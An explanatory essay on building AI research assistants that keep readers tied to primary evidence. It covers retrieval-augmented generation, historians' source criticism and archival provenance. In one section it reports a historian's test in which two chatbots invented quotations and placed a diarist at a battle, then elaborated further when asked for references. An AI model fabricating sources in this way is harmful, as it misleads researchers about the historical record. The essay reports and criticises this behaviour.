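# Designing AI research assistants that keep users anchored to primary evidence

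## What do AI research assistants do with primary evidence?

An AI research assistant finds, reads and summarises sources for a user. It runs on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some archives and national libraries now offer an assistant on their websites, and many researchers use general-purpose ones.

The National Library of Luxembourg's website has a chatbot that answers questions from its digitised newspapers. When a visitor asks what happened on 1 January 1944, the chatbot writes a paragraph and lists newspaper articles underneath. According to eluxemburgensia.lu's *F.A.Q*, these are the articles from which the chatbot gathered its information. The visitor can open them or read only the paragraph.

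The chatbot here has both found documents and written an account of the past, whereas a search engine only finds documents. Finn and Khosrowi (2026) worry in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of "instant history"* that providers blur these two jobs. Finola Finn, a cultural historian, repeats in *Artificial intelligence and history* (2026), an article from C2DH, the contemporary history centre at the University of Luxembourg, that designers should make clear whether a chatbot is for navigating an archive or for analysing its contents.

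### Primary and secondary sources

Historians would put the newspaper and the chatbot's paragraph in different classes of evidence. A primary source is a document or object produced by, or close to, the events or people under study. Letters, ledgers, photographs, court records and emails can qualify. A secondary source is a later account that interprets primary sources, such as a biography or a work of history. *Guidelines for Secondary Source Literacy for History*, from RUSA, a division of the American Library Association, identifies secondary sources by their interpretation, analysis or commentary.

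The professional definitions of "primary source" differ slightly on timing. The glossary in *Guidelines for Primary Source Literacy* (2018), by the SAA-ACRL/RBMS Joint Task Force of American archivists and research librarians, limits the term to material from the time under study. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary also includes what an eyewitness recalled later. A memoir of the 1940s written in 1975 therefore counts under the dictionary's definition but not the glossary's.

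A bigger difficulty for anyone building an assistant is that no document is primary in itself. UNT Libraries' *Scholars’ Definitions of Primary Sources* includes a definition from Yale's library under which the same document may be primary in one investigation and secondary in another. The Society of American Archivists gives the example of Carl Sandburg's biography of Abraham Lincoln, which is primary for a researcher studying Sandburg but secondary for one studying Lincoln.

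The same is true of the January 1944 newspaper, which was published when Luxembourg was under German occupation and the Nazis controlled its press. It is a primary source for wartime opinion, or at least for the opinion the occupiers allowed into print. It is a secondary account of a battle on the Eastern Front, and a poor one if an editor far from the fighting rewrote an army communiqué. Archivists traditionally class newspapers of the day as primary anyway, even when the reporter compiled the story from witnesses, as the Society of American Archivists notes. A library's "primary sources" label on a whole collection therefore does not establish whether a given page can support a given claim.

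Other fields use "primary" and "secondary" differently. In science, the data and the paper that first reports them are primary, and a review article is secondary. In law, "primary" means authoritative. UNSW Library's *legal research* guide lists legislation, court decisions, treaties and constitutions as primary sources, and legal encyclopedias among the secondary ones. A judgment is therefore a primary source for the law, even though its description of the crime is a judge's account of other people's evidence. For journalists, the equivalent of a primary source is the original recording. PBS, the American public broadcaster, tells its producers to try to make sure nobody has manipulated a video, for example by checking its metadata, and to consider linking to the original.

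For the visitor asking about 1944, the chatbot's paragraph is a secondary account. Unlike an ordinary history book, it may contain parts that have no source. For a historian of chatbots, the same paragraph would be a primary source, and C2DH reports that Frédéric Clavert, a colleague of Finn's, studies AI output this way.

### How a model can state things without a source

A language model is a program that predicts text. During training, its developers run a huge amount of text through it and adjust its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until it predicts the next token (a word or part of one) well from those before. More training shapes the predictions into useful replies. To answer a question, the model produces a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete.

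A model learns facts during training, along with grammar and style, and stores them in its parameters. A model trained on thousands of pages about the Second World War can give the date of the Normandy landings without consulting a book. But the parameters don't keep those pages in a form a reader could consult, or record which page supplied which fact, so when a model answers from training alone, there is no passage to open. The answer may well be right, especially about famous events, but about obscure ones the model can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one. In *The AI-Augmented Research Process*, Henriot (2025) warns fellow historians about made-up facts and references.

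A sourced claim is tied to a passage that the reader can open and that supports it. A claim with no supporting passage is unsourced, whether it comes from training, inference or invention. Readers can check a sourced claim against its passage, though the claim may still be false if the document is wrong, and an unsourced claim may still be true.

### Retrieval-augmented generation, step by step

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection and gives the model the passages it finds, and the model answers from them. Most archival assistants, which answer from one archive's digitised holdings, work this way. *chat.eluxemburgensia.lu* (Maurer, 2023) explains how the Luxembourg library built its own. The components date from 2023, but the steps still fairly represent the method.

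1. The developers cut the collection into pieces. They discarded articles of fewer than 100 characters and divided long ones, so that 8 million articles yielded 9.5 million chunks. Each chunk kept its newspaper, date and web address.
2. An embedding model turns every chunk into a vector, a list of numbers (1,536 of them in this case). Texts about similar things get similar vectors.
3. The same embedding model turns the user's question into a vector. In Luxembourg a translation step comes in as well, with German and French as its target languages, because a trial had shown the vectors clustering by language.
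4. A database looks for the chunks whose vectors lie closest to the question's. A common measure is cosine similarity: for a question vector q and a chunk vector d, it is q·d / (‖q‖ ‖d‖). The value is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
5. Software pastes the best chunks into a template. Maurer's example begins with an instruction to use only the information in the newspaper articles that follow. Then come articles from 1963 and 1966, each with its date, and last a question about when the Grand Duchess Charlotte Bridge went up.
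6. The language model writes a reply to this whole bundle of text, and the website shows the reply with the articles listed below it.

The instruction in step 5 is only a sentence in the prompt. It makes the model more likely to keep to the articles, but does not stop it from using what it learned in training, so a reply can mix the two. The list of articles applies to the whole reply and does not show the source of each sentence. A reader who doubts one sentence has to work out which article, if any, it came from.

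RAG also suits some questions much better than others, because the model receives only a few chunks of the collection. On eluxemburgensia.lu, the library tells users that the chatbot can answer only questions that a person could answer by reading a few articles. For example, it cannot list every opening date of the Schueberfouer, an annual funfair, unless a single article contains them all. The library recommends the old search bar for finding every mention of a person or place.

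### Deep research agents

In the simplest form of RAG, the software searches once and the model writes once. A deep research agent breaks the question into parts, writes its own queries, reviews the results, decides what is still missing and searches again, sometimes for a long time, before writing a long cited report. *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) describes a current OpenAI model that can work through an open historical problem from beginning to end, forming hypotheses along the way.

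This avoids the funfair problem in principle, since an agent can look up one year after another. It also makes the work harder to follow. Each query depends on how the model interpreted the earlier results, so confusing two people with the same name early on can misdirect all the later searches. The finished report may cite dozens of documents but omit the searches that failed.

Archives have begun to open their holdings to assistants run by other organisations. In September 2026 the Swedish National Archives (Riksarkivet) started a public test of a connection for the assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Vibe, described in *Test our new AI integration*. The connection lets an assistant search the archive's finding aids (descriptions of its holdings), retrieve images from a stock of over 50 million, and read machine transcriptions of handwritten documents. Riksarkivet reminds testers that assistants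 can misunderstand, misquote or be wrong. The archive controls what the assistant can reach, while the assistant's maker largely decides how answers are presented, including whether a quotation links to the image of the page.

### The chain from event to reader

In every kind of assistant, evidence passes through eight steps before it reaches the screen, and something can go wrong at each.

1. Someone makes a document. The writer may have seen little, may have had reason to lie, or may have left out whatever seemed too obvious to write down.
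2. An archive or library keeps it. Much never gets this far, and the SAA-ACRL/RBMS Joint Task Force wants researchers to ask what nobody recorded, what has not survived and what nobody collected.
3. Staff digitise it. Whatever they have not scanned is missing from the answers too, as historians found when they asked the Luxembourg chatbot about the Bommeleeër affair, a series of bombings in the 1980s, and got little back from a mostly pre-war collection, according to C2DH's *History’s New Chatty Companion* (2024).
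4. Software transcribes the image into text. One misread letter can change a surname and hide the page from every search for that person.
5. Developers index the text. When they split a long article, the less relevant part may be the one that reaches the model, which is how eluxemburgensia.lu explains replies that miss the point of the articles listed beneath them.
6. A search retrieves some of it. A query for "Gustave Simon" brought answers on two men, the Nazi governor of occupied Luxembourg and a singer who taught at the conservatoire, C2DH reports.
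7. The model summarises what the search retrieved. A summary can drop a qualifier, shift the tone or erase what was particular to the record, as Henriot cautions.
8. A person reads the result. The reader may take the summary for the document and never open the document.

Much of what AI research assistants do with primary evidence is older than AI. The SAA-ACRL/RBMS Joint Task Force uses the word mediation for whatever comes between a user and a source, and holds that "collections and databases are always mediated in some way". Catalogues and printed editions with introductions both mediate. A RAG assistant adds a new kind of index, a ranking that the user did not choose, and a summary. Unlike a torn page, these are hard for the user to notice, because a paragraph written from the wrong half of an article looks like any other paragraph.

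Later steps cannot reliably correct errors made in earlier ones. If the transcription turns 1914 into 1944, an accurate summary of it will repeat the error. A capable model may infer the right year from context, which helps the reader, but the transcription does not contain that year, and only the image of the page can confirm it.

### Three design aims

A designer who wants to keep users anchored to the documents can aim at three things.

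One aim is to separate sourced from unsourced claims. Suppose the reply about 1 January 1944 contains a sentence on ration cards, taken from an article, and another giving the date of the German invasion, which the model supplied from training. Both may be correct, but only the sentence on ration cards has a supporting passage, and the reader should be able to see that without checking every line. An assistant should also report when it finds nothing in the sources. C2DH lists among the Luxembourg chatbot's strengths that its summaries may report finding nothing.

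Another approach is to record where each claim came from. A citation gives the reader a place to look, while a provenance record also stores the steps from the original document to the sentence in the answer, including the scan, transcription, chunk, search and model used. If an answer confuses two men named Gustave Simon, a historian can use the record to tell whether the mistake happened in the search or the summary.

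The last task is to keep the user reading documents. Even if an answer labels every claim correctly and includes a complete provenance record, the user might not open a single page. That user would miss what surrounds the article in the January 1944 newspaper, including any sign of who controlled the paper. Software can make the page easy to reach, but the reader has to decide to open it, and a neat citation after every sentence might persuade some readers that they don't need to.

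## How do historians test a document before relying on it?

A reader who opens the newspaper of January 1944 still has to decide how much of it to believe. Historians use source criticism for this, testing what a document is, where it came from and what it can prove. Two Sorbonne historians, Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos, set out the procedure in a French manual of 1898, translated into English as *Introduction to the Study of History* (1904).

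Historians cannot observe the past directly, so they have to reason back from the traces it left, like a chemist who knows a series of experiments only from a laboratory boy's reports. To get from a written account to the event, they must reconstruct each step the writer took between seeing something and recording it. A mistake about any of those steps can ruin the conclusion.

The manual divides the work in two. In external criticism, the historian establishes whether the text is sound, who wrote it, when and where, and what the author copied from earlier texts. In internal criticism, the historian works out what the author meant, whether they believed it, and whether they were in a position to know.

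Langlois and Seignobos thought this kind of criticism ran against human nature, because people believe what they read and pass it on unless it is wildly improbable or something else contradicts it. They compared learning criticism to learning to swim, since a beginner in the water instinctively does what will drown him.

### External criticism

Historians first check whether the text is accurate. Most ancient documents survive only as copies of copies, and scribes misread words, skipped lines and "corrected" passages they did not understand. Some historians have built theories on a copyist's error that failed once someone restored the correct reading. Machine transcription of old handwriting carries the same risk.

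The historian then checks who wrote the document. A signature or a name on a title page creates only a presumption of authorship, which is strong for most modern documents and often weak for ancient ones. The forger Vrain-Lucas supplied the French mathematician Michel Chasles with autographs of Cleopatra, Vercingetorix and Mary Magdalene, and Chasles believed they were genuine. To check an attribution, the historian looks at the handwriting, the language, the set phrases and the facts the author mentions. A poem in an eleventh-century hand can't be the work of Saint Bonaventure, who was born in 1221. An undated text was probably written between the latest event its author knows of and the next one the author would surely have mentioned. Archivists' records of who has held a document also help.

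In 1440 the Italian humanist Lorenzo Valla used tests of this kind on the Donation of Constantine. In this supposed decree, the emperor Constantine grants the popes Rome, Italy and the western provinces after Pope Sylvester cures him of leprosy, and then retires to Byzantium. Almost everyone accepted it from the ninth century to the fifteenth, and at least ten popes cited it, as Christopher Coleman writes in his introduction to *The treatise of Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* (1922).

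Valla knew Latin well enough to recognize that the decree's wording was wrong. He objected that it has Constantine consulting his "satraps", a title for Persian governors that Roman emperors did not give their own officials. He also objected that it ranks Constantinople among the chief seats of the Church, although in a later passage Constantine is still planning to build a city in his own name at Byzantium. Coleman credits Valla with being the first to use changes in the meaning of words effectively as a historical test. Later scholars took the method further and traced the forgery's vocabulary to the papal chancery, most probably under Paul I, pope from 757 to 767.

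Valla had a political interest in the matter, as secretary to King Alfonso of Aragon, who was pressing claims to Italian territory against Pope Eugenius IV. Nicholas of Cusa had already made some of the same arguments about seven years earlier. A reader who knows about Alfonso has good reason to check Valla's reasoning, and anyone with enough Latin can do so because the evidence is in the wording of the decree. This makes his argument easier to assess than one from a neutral author who doesn't show his evidence.

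The Donation contains nothing reliable about Constantine, but it is good evidence for the eighth century, when somebody close to the papal court wanted a legal basis for power the popes had already acquired. External criticism quite often ends this way, with historians using the document to answer a different question from the one they started with.

Even a genuine document may be second-hand. The ninth-century chronicler Einhard borrowed passages from the Roman biographer Suetonius, and a historian who missed this would mistake descriptions of Roman emperors for facts about the Carolingians. If three chroniclers report an event and two of them copied the third, there is only one report. Langlois and Seignobos detect copying by looking for shared mistakes, as an examiner does with two candidates who sat side by side. They also praise German and English editors who printed a chronicle's borrowed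 passages in small type and the passages with no known source in larger type, so that readers could see at a glance how little of some celebrated chronicles was original. An AI assistant could similarly mark the sentences it took from documents.

Historians can also be too suspicious. The manual criticizes Père Hardouin, who held that medieval monks had written the works of Virgil and Horace, as scornfully as it criticizes Chasles. External criticism only removes bad documents, so a historian with a good one still has to find out what it proves.

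### Internal criticism

A document is "authentic" if its origin is certain, even if its contents are false. The manual warns that the word inspires more respect than it should.

Historians first work out what the author meant. A dictionary isn't enough for this, because a word's meaning can change with the period, the region, the writer and the sentence. *Suffragium*, for example, means "vote" in classical Latin and "help" in medieval Latin. Langlois and Seignobos therefore set the rule that nobody should use a phrase from a text without reading the whole text. Retrieval-augmented generation breaks this rule whenever it gives the model only one chunk of a longer article.

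Next the historian judges each statement in the document separately. A deed of sale gives a date, a place, a seller, a buyer and a price, and the clerk may have got the price right and the date wrong. The manual objects to sorting authors into trustworthy and untrustworthy and then believing everything the trustworthy ones wrote. Labels that rate a whole source as "reliable" encourage the same mistake.

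Historians apply two sets of checks to each statement, one of which concerns honesty. The author may have had something to gain, or may have had to follow an official form that did not fit the facts. People also distort the truth out of loyalty to a group, vanity, a wish to please the public or a taste for a good story. Historians have to judge vanity by the author's own standards. Charles IX of France falsely boasted of having organised the Massacre of St Bartholomew, which a modern reader might take for a confession.

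The other set concerns accuracy. The author may have been too far away to see, too busy to pay attention, or too bored to do more than fill in a form. According to the manual, many newspaper accounts of meetings come from reporters who were not there. The author may also have written from memory years later, or in answer to a question, which tends to shape the answer.

Tone doesn't help historians test a document. Langlois and Seignobos call the "accent of sincerity" an illusion, because a practised liar sounds more convinced than an honest person who is unsure. Abundant precise detail doesn't prove accuracy either, since it shows only that a sincere author had imagination or that an insincere one had nerve. They even recommend extra suspicion of especially vivid passages. This advice suits chatbots well, because language models can write fluently even when they are wrong.

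Most statements in most documents are second-hand. A general describing his own battle relies largely on what his officers told him. The historian therefore has to trace a statement back from person to person to someone who saw the event, and usually the sources don't go back that far. Old collections of Arab traditions are an exception, because they list the people who passed each tradition on. In *Apologie pour l'Histoire ou Métier d'Historien*, which he was writing in 1942, the French medievalist Marc Bloch recalls how a message changed as men passed it back during a night march in the trenches. It started as a warning about shell holes on the left, but the last man heard an order to go left, took a step that way and fell in.

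These tests leave the historian with statements that are more or less probable. To get beyond probability, Langlois and Seignobos require agreement between independent observers, and a hundred repetitions of one observation still count as one. They prefer partial agreement to complete agreement, because two people who really saw the same event never describe it identically, and matching accounts suggest copying. When accounts conflict, the historian should not average them. If one person says that two and two make four and another says five, the answer is not four and a half. A model that summarises conflicting sources by blending them makes this mistake.

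When only one author reports something, the manual's rule is to name that author and assert nothing further, as in "Thucydides states" or "Caesar says." Historians constantly break this rule, as the manual's authors admit, so the best-known "facts" of some periods are claims by a single writer that no other writer was there to dispute.

### Evidence nobody meant to leave

Bloch thought that such manuals focused too much on narratives. Archaeologists at Ur, in Mesopotamia, found beads of a stone whose nearest deposits were in India or near Lake Baikal, and concluded that the city had traded over vast distances. The conclusion may be weak, but with evidence like this the historian can examine the objects directly instead of relying on a witness's report.

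This led Bloch to divide evidence by its maker's intention. Herodotus wrote so that people would remember the deeds of Greeks and barbarians. The merchants of medieval Lucca wrote their business letters for each other and would have resented a historian reading them. The British historian Arthur Marwick called these two kinds witting and unwitting testimony. In a passage that *Marwick on Witting and Unwitting Testimony* reproduces, he explains that unwitting testimony often consists of things the author took for granted because everyone at the time knew them.

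The same document can contain both intended and unintended evidence. Bloch estimated that at least three quarters of the biographies of saints from the early Middle Ages contain no solid information about the saints. They are still invaluable as evidence of how people lived and thought at the time of writing, which no author was trying to describe. Unintended evidence can also mislead. Bloch mentions forged papal bulls and dishonest business letters, though their writers were not trying to deceive historians.

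Summaries tend to leave out this kind of evidence. A good summary of a saint's life keeps the miracles and the holy death, because these are what the author set out to tell, and omits the passing remark about what the peasants ate, which a historian of diet needs. An assistant may find the remark for a user who asks about diet, if the search returns the right chunk, but a user who hasn't yet thought of diet will never learn that it was there. Bloch insisted that research starts with a question, and he considered it terrible advice to tell a beginner to wait for inspiration from the documents. But he also wanted the list of questions to stay open to surprises, and those mostly come from reading more than one asked for.

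### What a footnote promises

Historians do all this testing before they publish, and readers see little of it apart from the footnotes. In *The Footnote* (1997), his history of the practice, the Princeton historian Anthony Grafton argues that no number of footnotes can prove every statement in a book. Their purpose is more modest: to persuade readers that the historian has done a respectable amount of work, and to identify the main sources the historian actually used.

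The footnote's second job is to convey the historian's promise that they consulted this document and used it for this sentence, and that the reader can check it. Footnotes seldom explain how the historian got from the document to the interpretation, though a critical reader can often work out part of the reasoning.

Bloch approved of the list of archive references at the front of a serious history book but thought it insufficient. In the English translation, *The historian's craft*, he also asks for a chapter, or passages at the turning points of the argument, with a title like "How can I know what I am about to say?" He believed that even lay readers would enjoy it.

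A citation in an AI answer looks like a footnote, and readers are likely to trust it like one. A row of small numbers suggests that someone has done the research, even if no one has. Audits of AI citations test whether the cited passage supports the sentence.

### How historians read, and what fact-checkers do better

In *On the Reading of Historical Texts* (1991), Sam Wineburg, an educational psychologist then at the University of Washington, describes a study of how historians read in practice. He gave eight historians and eight high school students the same eight documents about the Battle of Lexington, where the American Revolutionary War began in 1775. The documents included eyewitness accounts, newspaper articles, a school textbook passage and an extract from a novel. Participants read aloud and voiced their thoughts as they went, then ranked the documents by how much they trusted them.

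The students were strong academically, having taken four years of history and averaged 1227 on the SAT, the American college entrance test. Half of the historians did not specialise in American history, and one medievalist could answer only a third of the questions on a short factual quiz about the American Revolution. Two students scored higher than one of the historians on that quiz.

Yet historians checked who had written a document before reading it 98% of the time, while students did so 31% of the time. The textbook passage described the colonial militia standing their ground at Lexington, which contradicts the first-hand accounts from both sides. Historians ranked it last of the eight documents, below the novel. One of the best students, whom Wineburg calls Darrel, ranked it first because it was "just reporting the facts".

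Wineburg identified three habits in the historians' reading. Baron (2012), in *Understanding Historical Thinking at Historic Sites*, defines sourcing as looking first at where a document comes from and corroboration as comparing documents with one another. The third habit, contextualisation, means placing a document in its time and circumstances. For example, one historian noticed that a letter to Britain about the battle mentioned Massachusetts and "her sister colonies". The historian remembered that the colonies had struggled to stay united, and concluded that the writer was also appealing for support at home.

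The historians were not always right. Two of them objected to the word "peasants" in the diary of Ezra Stiles, president of Yale, and took him for a snob. Wineburg looked the word up and found that in 1775 it could be an insult or simply mean people who worked the land. But in a later comparison with expert writers, Wineburg notes that the historians generally second-guessed themselves and added many qualifications, while the students settled on an interpretation quickly and seldom reconsidered it.

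The percentages describe how a small sample of sixteen people read one packet of papers. Other researchers have still found the task useful. Marino, writing for the Society for History Education, counts three studies that repeated the procedure with teachers, student teachers and high school students.

*Lateral Reading* (2017), a later study by Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, found that professional fact-checkers reached sounder conclusions about websites than historians or students did, in a fraction of the time. Ten historians, ten fact-checkers and twenty-five Stanford undergraduates judged live websites. One task compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors in the United States, with the American College of Pediatricians, a far smaller group that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Many historians and students stayed on the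 page and read it carefully, and official-looking logos, names and web addresses often misled them. The fact-checkers glanced at the page, left it, and opened new tabs to find out what others had written about the organisation, a method Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading.

This result is compatible with the one from 1991 because the material was different. Wineburg's Lexington documents had accurate labels, so a historian who read the label learned something true, whereas a website's label is written by whoever wants to be believed. Langlois and Seignobos had warned that an indication of authorship is only a presumption, and it was the fact-checkers who treated it that way. They did external criticism first and put off close reading until they knew whether the page was worth it.

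An assistant should therefore make it easy to check other sources as well as to open the document itself, and should draw its description of an author or publisher from independent sources. Lateral reading works for organisations that journalists and rivals have written about, but not for a private diary that nobody has discussed.

### A schoolgirl's diary and three chatbots

Jordan Sand, who teaches Japanese history at Georgetown University, uses such a diary in class. The writer, whom he calls Setsuko S., was sixteen in 1944. She had moved to the countryside in Shizuoka to escape the war and was attending school while working in an aircraft factory. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, Sand (2026) describes a one-paragraph entry she wrote about the Battle of Saipan, fought over a Pacific island that American forces had captured the month before.

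Setsuko never went to Saipan. In the last days of the battle, Japanese civilians on the island killed themselves, and Robert Sherrod, a writer for the American magazine *Time*, reported this in sensational terms. Japan had lost direct communication with the island, so its newspapers took the story from the American press and exaggerated it. Setsuko read one of those newspapers and on 20 August wrote an even more dramatic account.

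External criticism of the entry is fairly straightforward. The author, place and date are known. Sand translated the paragraph from an edition that Setsuko's family printed privately in 2019, so a very strict historian would want to compare the printed text with the manuscript. Setsuko names her source in the first line, where she writes that the day's newspaper had reported on a *New York Times* report. Sand, however, traces the story to *Time*. The *New York Times* may have repeated Sherrod's account, or somebody in Japan may have mixed up the two titles. Historians can't tell which from the entry alone.

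The entry does less well under internal criticism. Setsuko could have known what happened on Saipan only through the newspaper, so her entry adds no independent support to Sherrod's story. She also had a reader to please, because Japanese schools set diaries as homework and as a form of self-discipline. She ends by hoping to become as strong as the women who died, a line that Sand thinks must have pleased a patriotic teacher. She may well have meant it. But two years later she was working as a nanny for an American family in occupied Tokyo, who grew fond enough of her to help pay for college. Sand tells his students about her later life so that they won't take the entry as proof of an unbending national character.

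The paragraph is therefore nearly worthless as evidence about Saipan but excellent as evidence about Shizuoka. It records what a wartime newspaper offered its readers, that the paper openly used an American source, and what a clever schoolgirl thought she ought to feel. She wasn't trying to inform anyone about Japanese propaganda, so the paragraph is a very pure example of unintended testimony in Bloch's sense.

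At the end of the spring 2026 semester, a strange misquotation in a student's paper made Sand wonder whether a language model had access to his translation, which is not online. He asked Gemini Pro, ChatGPT and DeepSeek what Setsuko S. had written about Saipan in her diary.

The same questions give very different results when applied to the chatbots' answers. On the author's identity and location, Gemini's answer described her as a typist for a company on Saipan, and ChatGPT's also placed her in the battle. On authenticity, ChatGPT's answer included several lines of direct quotation, all false. On earlier sources, the diary in Gemini's answer opened with "Now begins our cave life", a phrase Sand quickly found in the diary of an unidentified Japanese soldier, which popular accounts of the battle often quote. Einhard borrowed from Suetonius in a similar way, but Gemini's answer also attributed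 the borrowed words to a new author.

Historians ask whether the writer could have known what the document reports. Neither model had access to the diary, and the answers included vivid details, such as American ships filling the horizon, of the kind Langlois and Seignobos advised readers to distrust. Historians also ask what purpose the document served. Sand suspects that companies design chatbots to keep users hooked, and points out that one answer called the diary "one of the most powerful civilian testimonies". He may be right, but his test cannot establish it. His other explanation, which requires fewer assumptions, is that most English-language writing connecting Japan with Saipan is about the battle, so a model asked about a Japanese woman, a diary and Saipan produces a battle diary.

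Corroboration is the most worrying test. Gemini and ChatGPT learned from much the same public text and share its slant, so their agreement is no better as evidence than that of two chroniclers with a common source. A user who put the question to both would have found that each placed Setsuko in the battle, and might have felt reassured. Asking for references did not help, because both chatbots built further on what they had invented.

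DeepSeek correctly answered that it had no information on any "widely known public records or verifiable historical sources" for the diary. Researchers call such a reply abstention, and it was the only useful answer of the three.

Sand is right to hesitate to draw a general conclusion from one quick search. He ran an informal test with one diary and a few follow-up questions, and he could have got other answers on another day or from a newer model. He also tested what chatbots do without a document, and any of the three might have handled the paragraph well if given the text. Sand nevertheless comes to think that invention is fundamental to the design of generative AI. DeepSeek's reply is evidence against this, since DeepSeek is also generative AI.

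### Questions for an assistant that cites a document

Some teachers now have students ask a historian's questions about AI output. The Critical AI Literacy Team's *Understanding AI as a Historical Source* (2024) is one such exercise, with headings for provenance, authority, accuracy, bias and purpose. It is good training, but students can't answer some of the questions, such as which training data lay behind a reply. An assistant can much more easily answer questions about the documents it cites. For each document, it should be able to answer the following questions or say that it can't.

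1. Did the assistant retrieve this passage, or is it relying on someone else's account of it?
2. Is the text an original, a transcription, a translation or an excerpt, and where can the reader see the earliest surviving version?
3. Who made the document, when and where, and does anyone besides its maker confirm this?
4. Has anybody challenged its authenticity?
5. Which parts did the author take from earlier texts?
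6. What comes before and after the passage, and did any of its words mean something different at the time?
7. Did the author see what the passage describes, and if not, through whom did the news arrive?
8. For whom was the author writing, and what did the author stand to gain?
9. Which other documents agree or disagree, and are they independent of this one?
10. Is the passage evidence of what happened, or of what somebody believed, was told or wanted others to think?

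## What do archivists record about a document, and what does an AI index lose?

A reader can't answer some of these questions from the document alone. An unsigned letter doesn't identify its author, and a copy seldom shows who made it or why. Historians often depend on archivists, who record where a document came from, what was stored with it and who has kept it since.

### Provenance, order and custody

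Archivists keep together everything that one person, family or organisation created or received, rather than arranging it by subject as libraries do with books. They call the result a fonds. Under the principle of provenance, or *respect des fonds*, they keep records of different origins apart to preserve their context, as *Gatekeeping Algorithms with Human Ethical Bias* (2018) explains. The French interior ministry prescribed this in 1841, and the Dutch archivists Samuel Muller, Johan Feith and Robert Fruin built a full set of rules around it in their 1898 manual.

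Provenance is evidence of what happened to a document. If a factory owner's letter sits among the papers of the labour inspectorate, it very probably reached the inspectors. If the only copy is in the owner's own papers, he may never have sent it. A librarian who refiled the letter under "factories" in either case would remove the evidence of whether it was sent.

The Dutch manual also told archivists to respect original order, the arrangement that the creator gave the records. Oard (2023) explains in *Known by the Company it Keeps* that this order preserves evidence of what the creator was doing. Keeping it also saves archivists work, and an arrangement that helped a government office find its papers will probably help a researcher who learns it.

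The heading a document was filed under can be revealing. In *Archivalisation and Archiving*, Eric Ketelaar, a former national archivist of the Netherlands, gives the example of officials who filed papers about gypsies under "police administration". Libraries update such terms, and the Dewey classification now uses "Romany people". An archivist who did the same would remove the evidence that the state had treated a whole people as a police matter. Ketelaar also describes how the anthropologist Ann Stoler, in the colonial archives of the Netherlands Indies, found warnings about the "danger" of contact between white children and their *ayas*, or nursemaids, in secret reports on the political situation. In a household manual, the same warnings would look like advice on childcare.

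The folder a letter is filed in can change how we read it. Between 1963 and 1973 the US State Department filed its papers by subject code and country. Oard notes that POL 15-1 stood for the executive branch of a government and POL 27-12 for war crimes. Suppose a short letter reports only that a Dr Weber has left São Paulo for a farm inland. Weber is presumably connected to the government if the letter is in the Brazilian folder for POL 15-1, but he appears to be fleeing if it is in the one for POL 27-12. A historian who saw only a scan of the page would have no reason to suspect him.

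Oard, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, measured how much neighbouring documents have in common, using 3,205 scanned documents on Brazilian politics from 35 boxes of these State Department files. He indexed each box using the first pages of three documents, then had software guess which box another document came from, based on its first page. The first guess was right 27.9% of the time, compared with 2.9% for random guessing, and one of the first two guesses was right 40.4% of the time. The files come from one unusually systematic office, so the results might be worse for a politician's jumbled private papers. Still, the experiment supports the archivists' view that where a document is filed gives some indication of its contents, even if nobody has scanned it.

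Archivists also care about custody. In his 1922 manual, the British archivist Hilary Jenkinson called for an unbroken line of responsible keepers from the office that made a record to the archive that holds it. This gives historians reason to believe that nobody inserted a forgery or removed an embarrassing page. Vrain-Lucas could show no such history for the Cleopatra letters he forged. Theodore Schellenberg, who faced far more paper at the US National Archives, was less strict. In *Modern Archives* (1956), he accepted a reasonable presumption that records came from the office that offered them. He also thought archivists had to choose what to keep, whereas Jenkinson preferred to leave that choice to the offices.

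### What never reaches the archive

The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) keeps only 2% to 5% of the federal records generated each year, according to Axios, and holds about 13.5 billion pages. Most federal records therefore never become available to historians, and much of what happens is never recorded.

The anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot called this "silencing the past". Silences arise when people record facts, when they create archives, and when historians research and tell the story. Ketelaar repeats Trouillot's example of slave registers that left out births because the clerks saw no point in registering a child until it was fairly certain to live. Ketelaar found something similar in the Netherlands of the 1990s, where a baby who died before registration got neither a birth certificate nor a death certificate. Officials certified only that the child was not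 alive when the parents came to declare the birth.

Ketelaar coined the word archivalisation for the conscious or unconscious choice to consider something worth archiving. This choice comes before any record exists, so searching the records can't recover what it left out. An assistant that searched Trouillot's registers for births would find none. It could correctly report that the sources don't mention any, but a user might conclude that few children were born. A better reply would explain that the clerks did not register births. The assistant could get this from an archivist's description of the registers, but probably not from the registers themselves.

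Other gaps are deliberate. Moss and Thomas, in *Archival Silences*, question whether "silence" is too gentle a word for destruction and concealment. An assistant cannot tell from a gap alone whether a clerk thought something too trivial to record or a minister had the file burned.

Records that do survive may still be hard to find. Oard cites a count from the Smithsonian Institution's anthropological archives, where only a quarter of the 314 collections had an online finding aid in 2019. He also calculated that NARA would need 375 years to digitise its paper records at its early 2023 pace. NARA has since planned to go much faster, and its *Open Government Plan 6.0* sets a target of 550 million digital copies online in the 2027 fiscal year. If each copy is one page, this would be about 4% of NARA's holdings.

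### What indexing removes

A RAG assistant starts with whatever information is left. The European Parliament's Archibot is a good example to follow step by step because Ludovic Delépine, who works at the Parliament's archives, has described it in some detail. In *Future-proofing archives in the digital age*, Delépine (2025) explains that his unit uploads whole fonds rather than individual documents, and only after archivists have processed them, which is a better start than many digitised collections get.

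In *Archives, archival bond, and digital representation*, Critelli (2025) writes that institutions often scan documents and put the images online without showing the relations between them, which archivists call the archival bond. Films and sound recordings, for example, often end up on a different website from the letters about them. Critelli shows that this loss can be avoided, at least on a small scale, by arranging samples from the fonds of Unitelefilm, an Italian film company, so that users could move through its series and files on screen. A scan can also hide physical evidence, such as a change of ink or handwriting.

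Transcription can introduce errors. In one of Oard's documents, a March 1969 cable from the American embassy in Brazil, the software transcribed the place of origin as "RIO HE JANFIRO". It transcribed the city's name correctly a few lines later, so a search for Rio de Janeiro would probably still find the cable.

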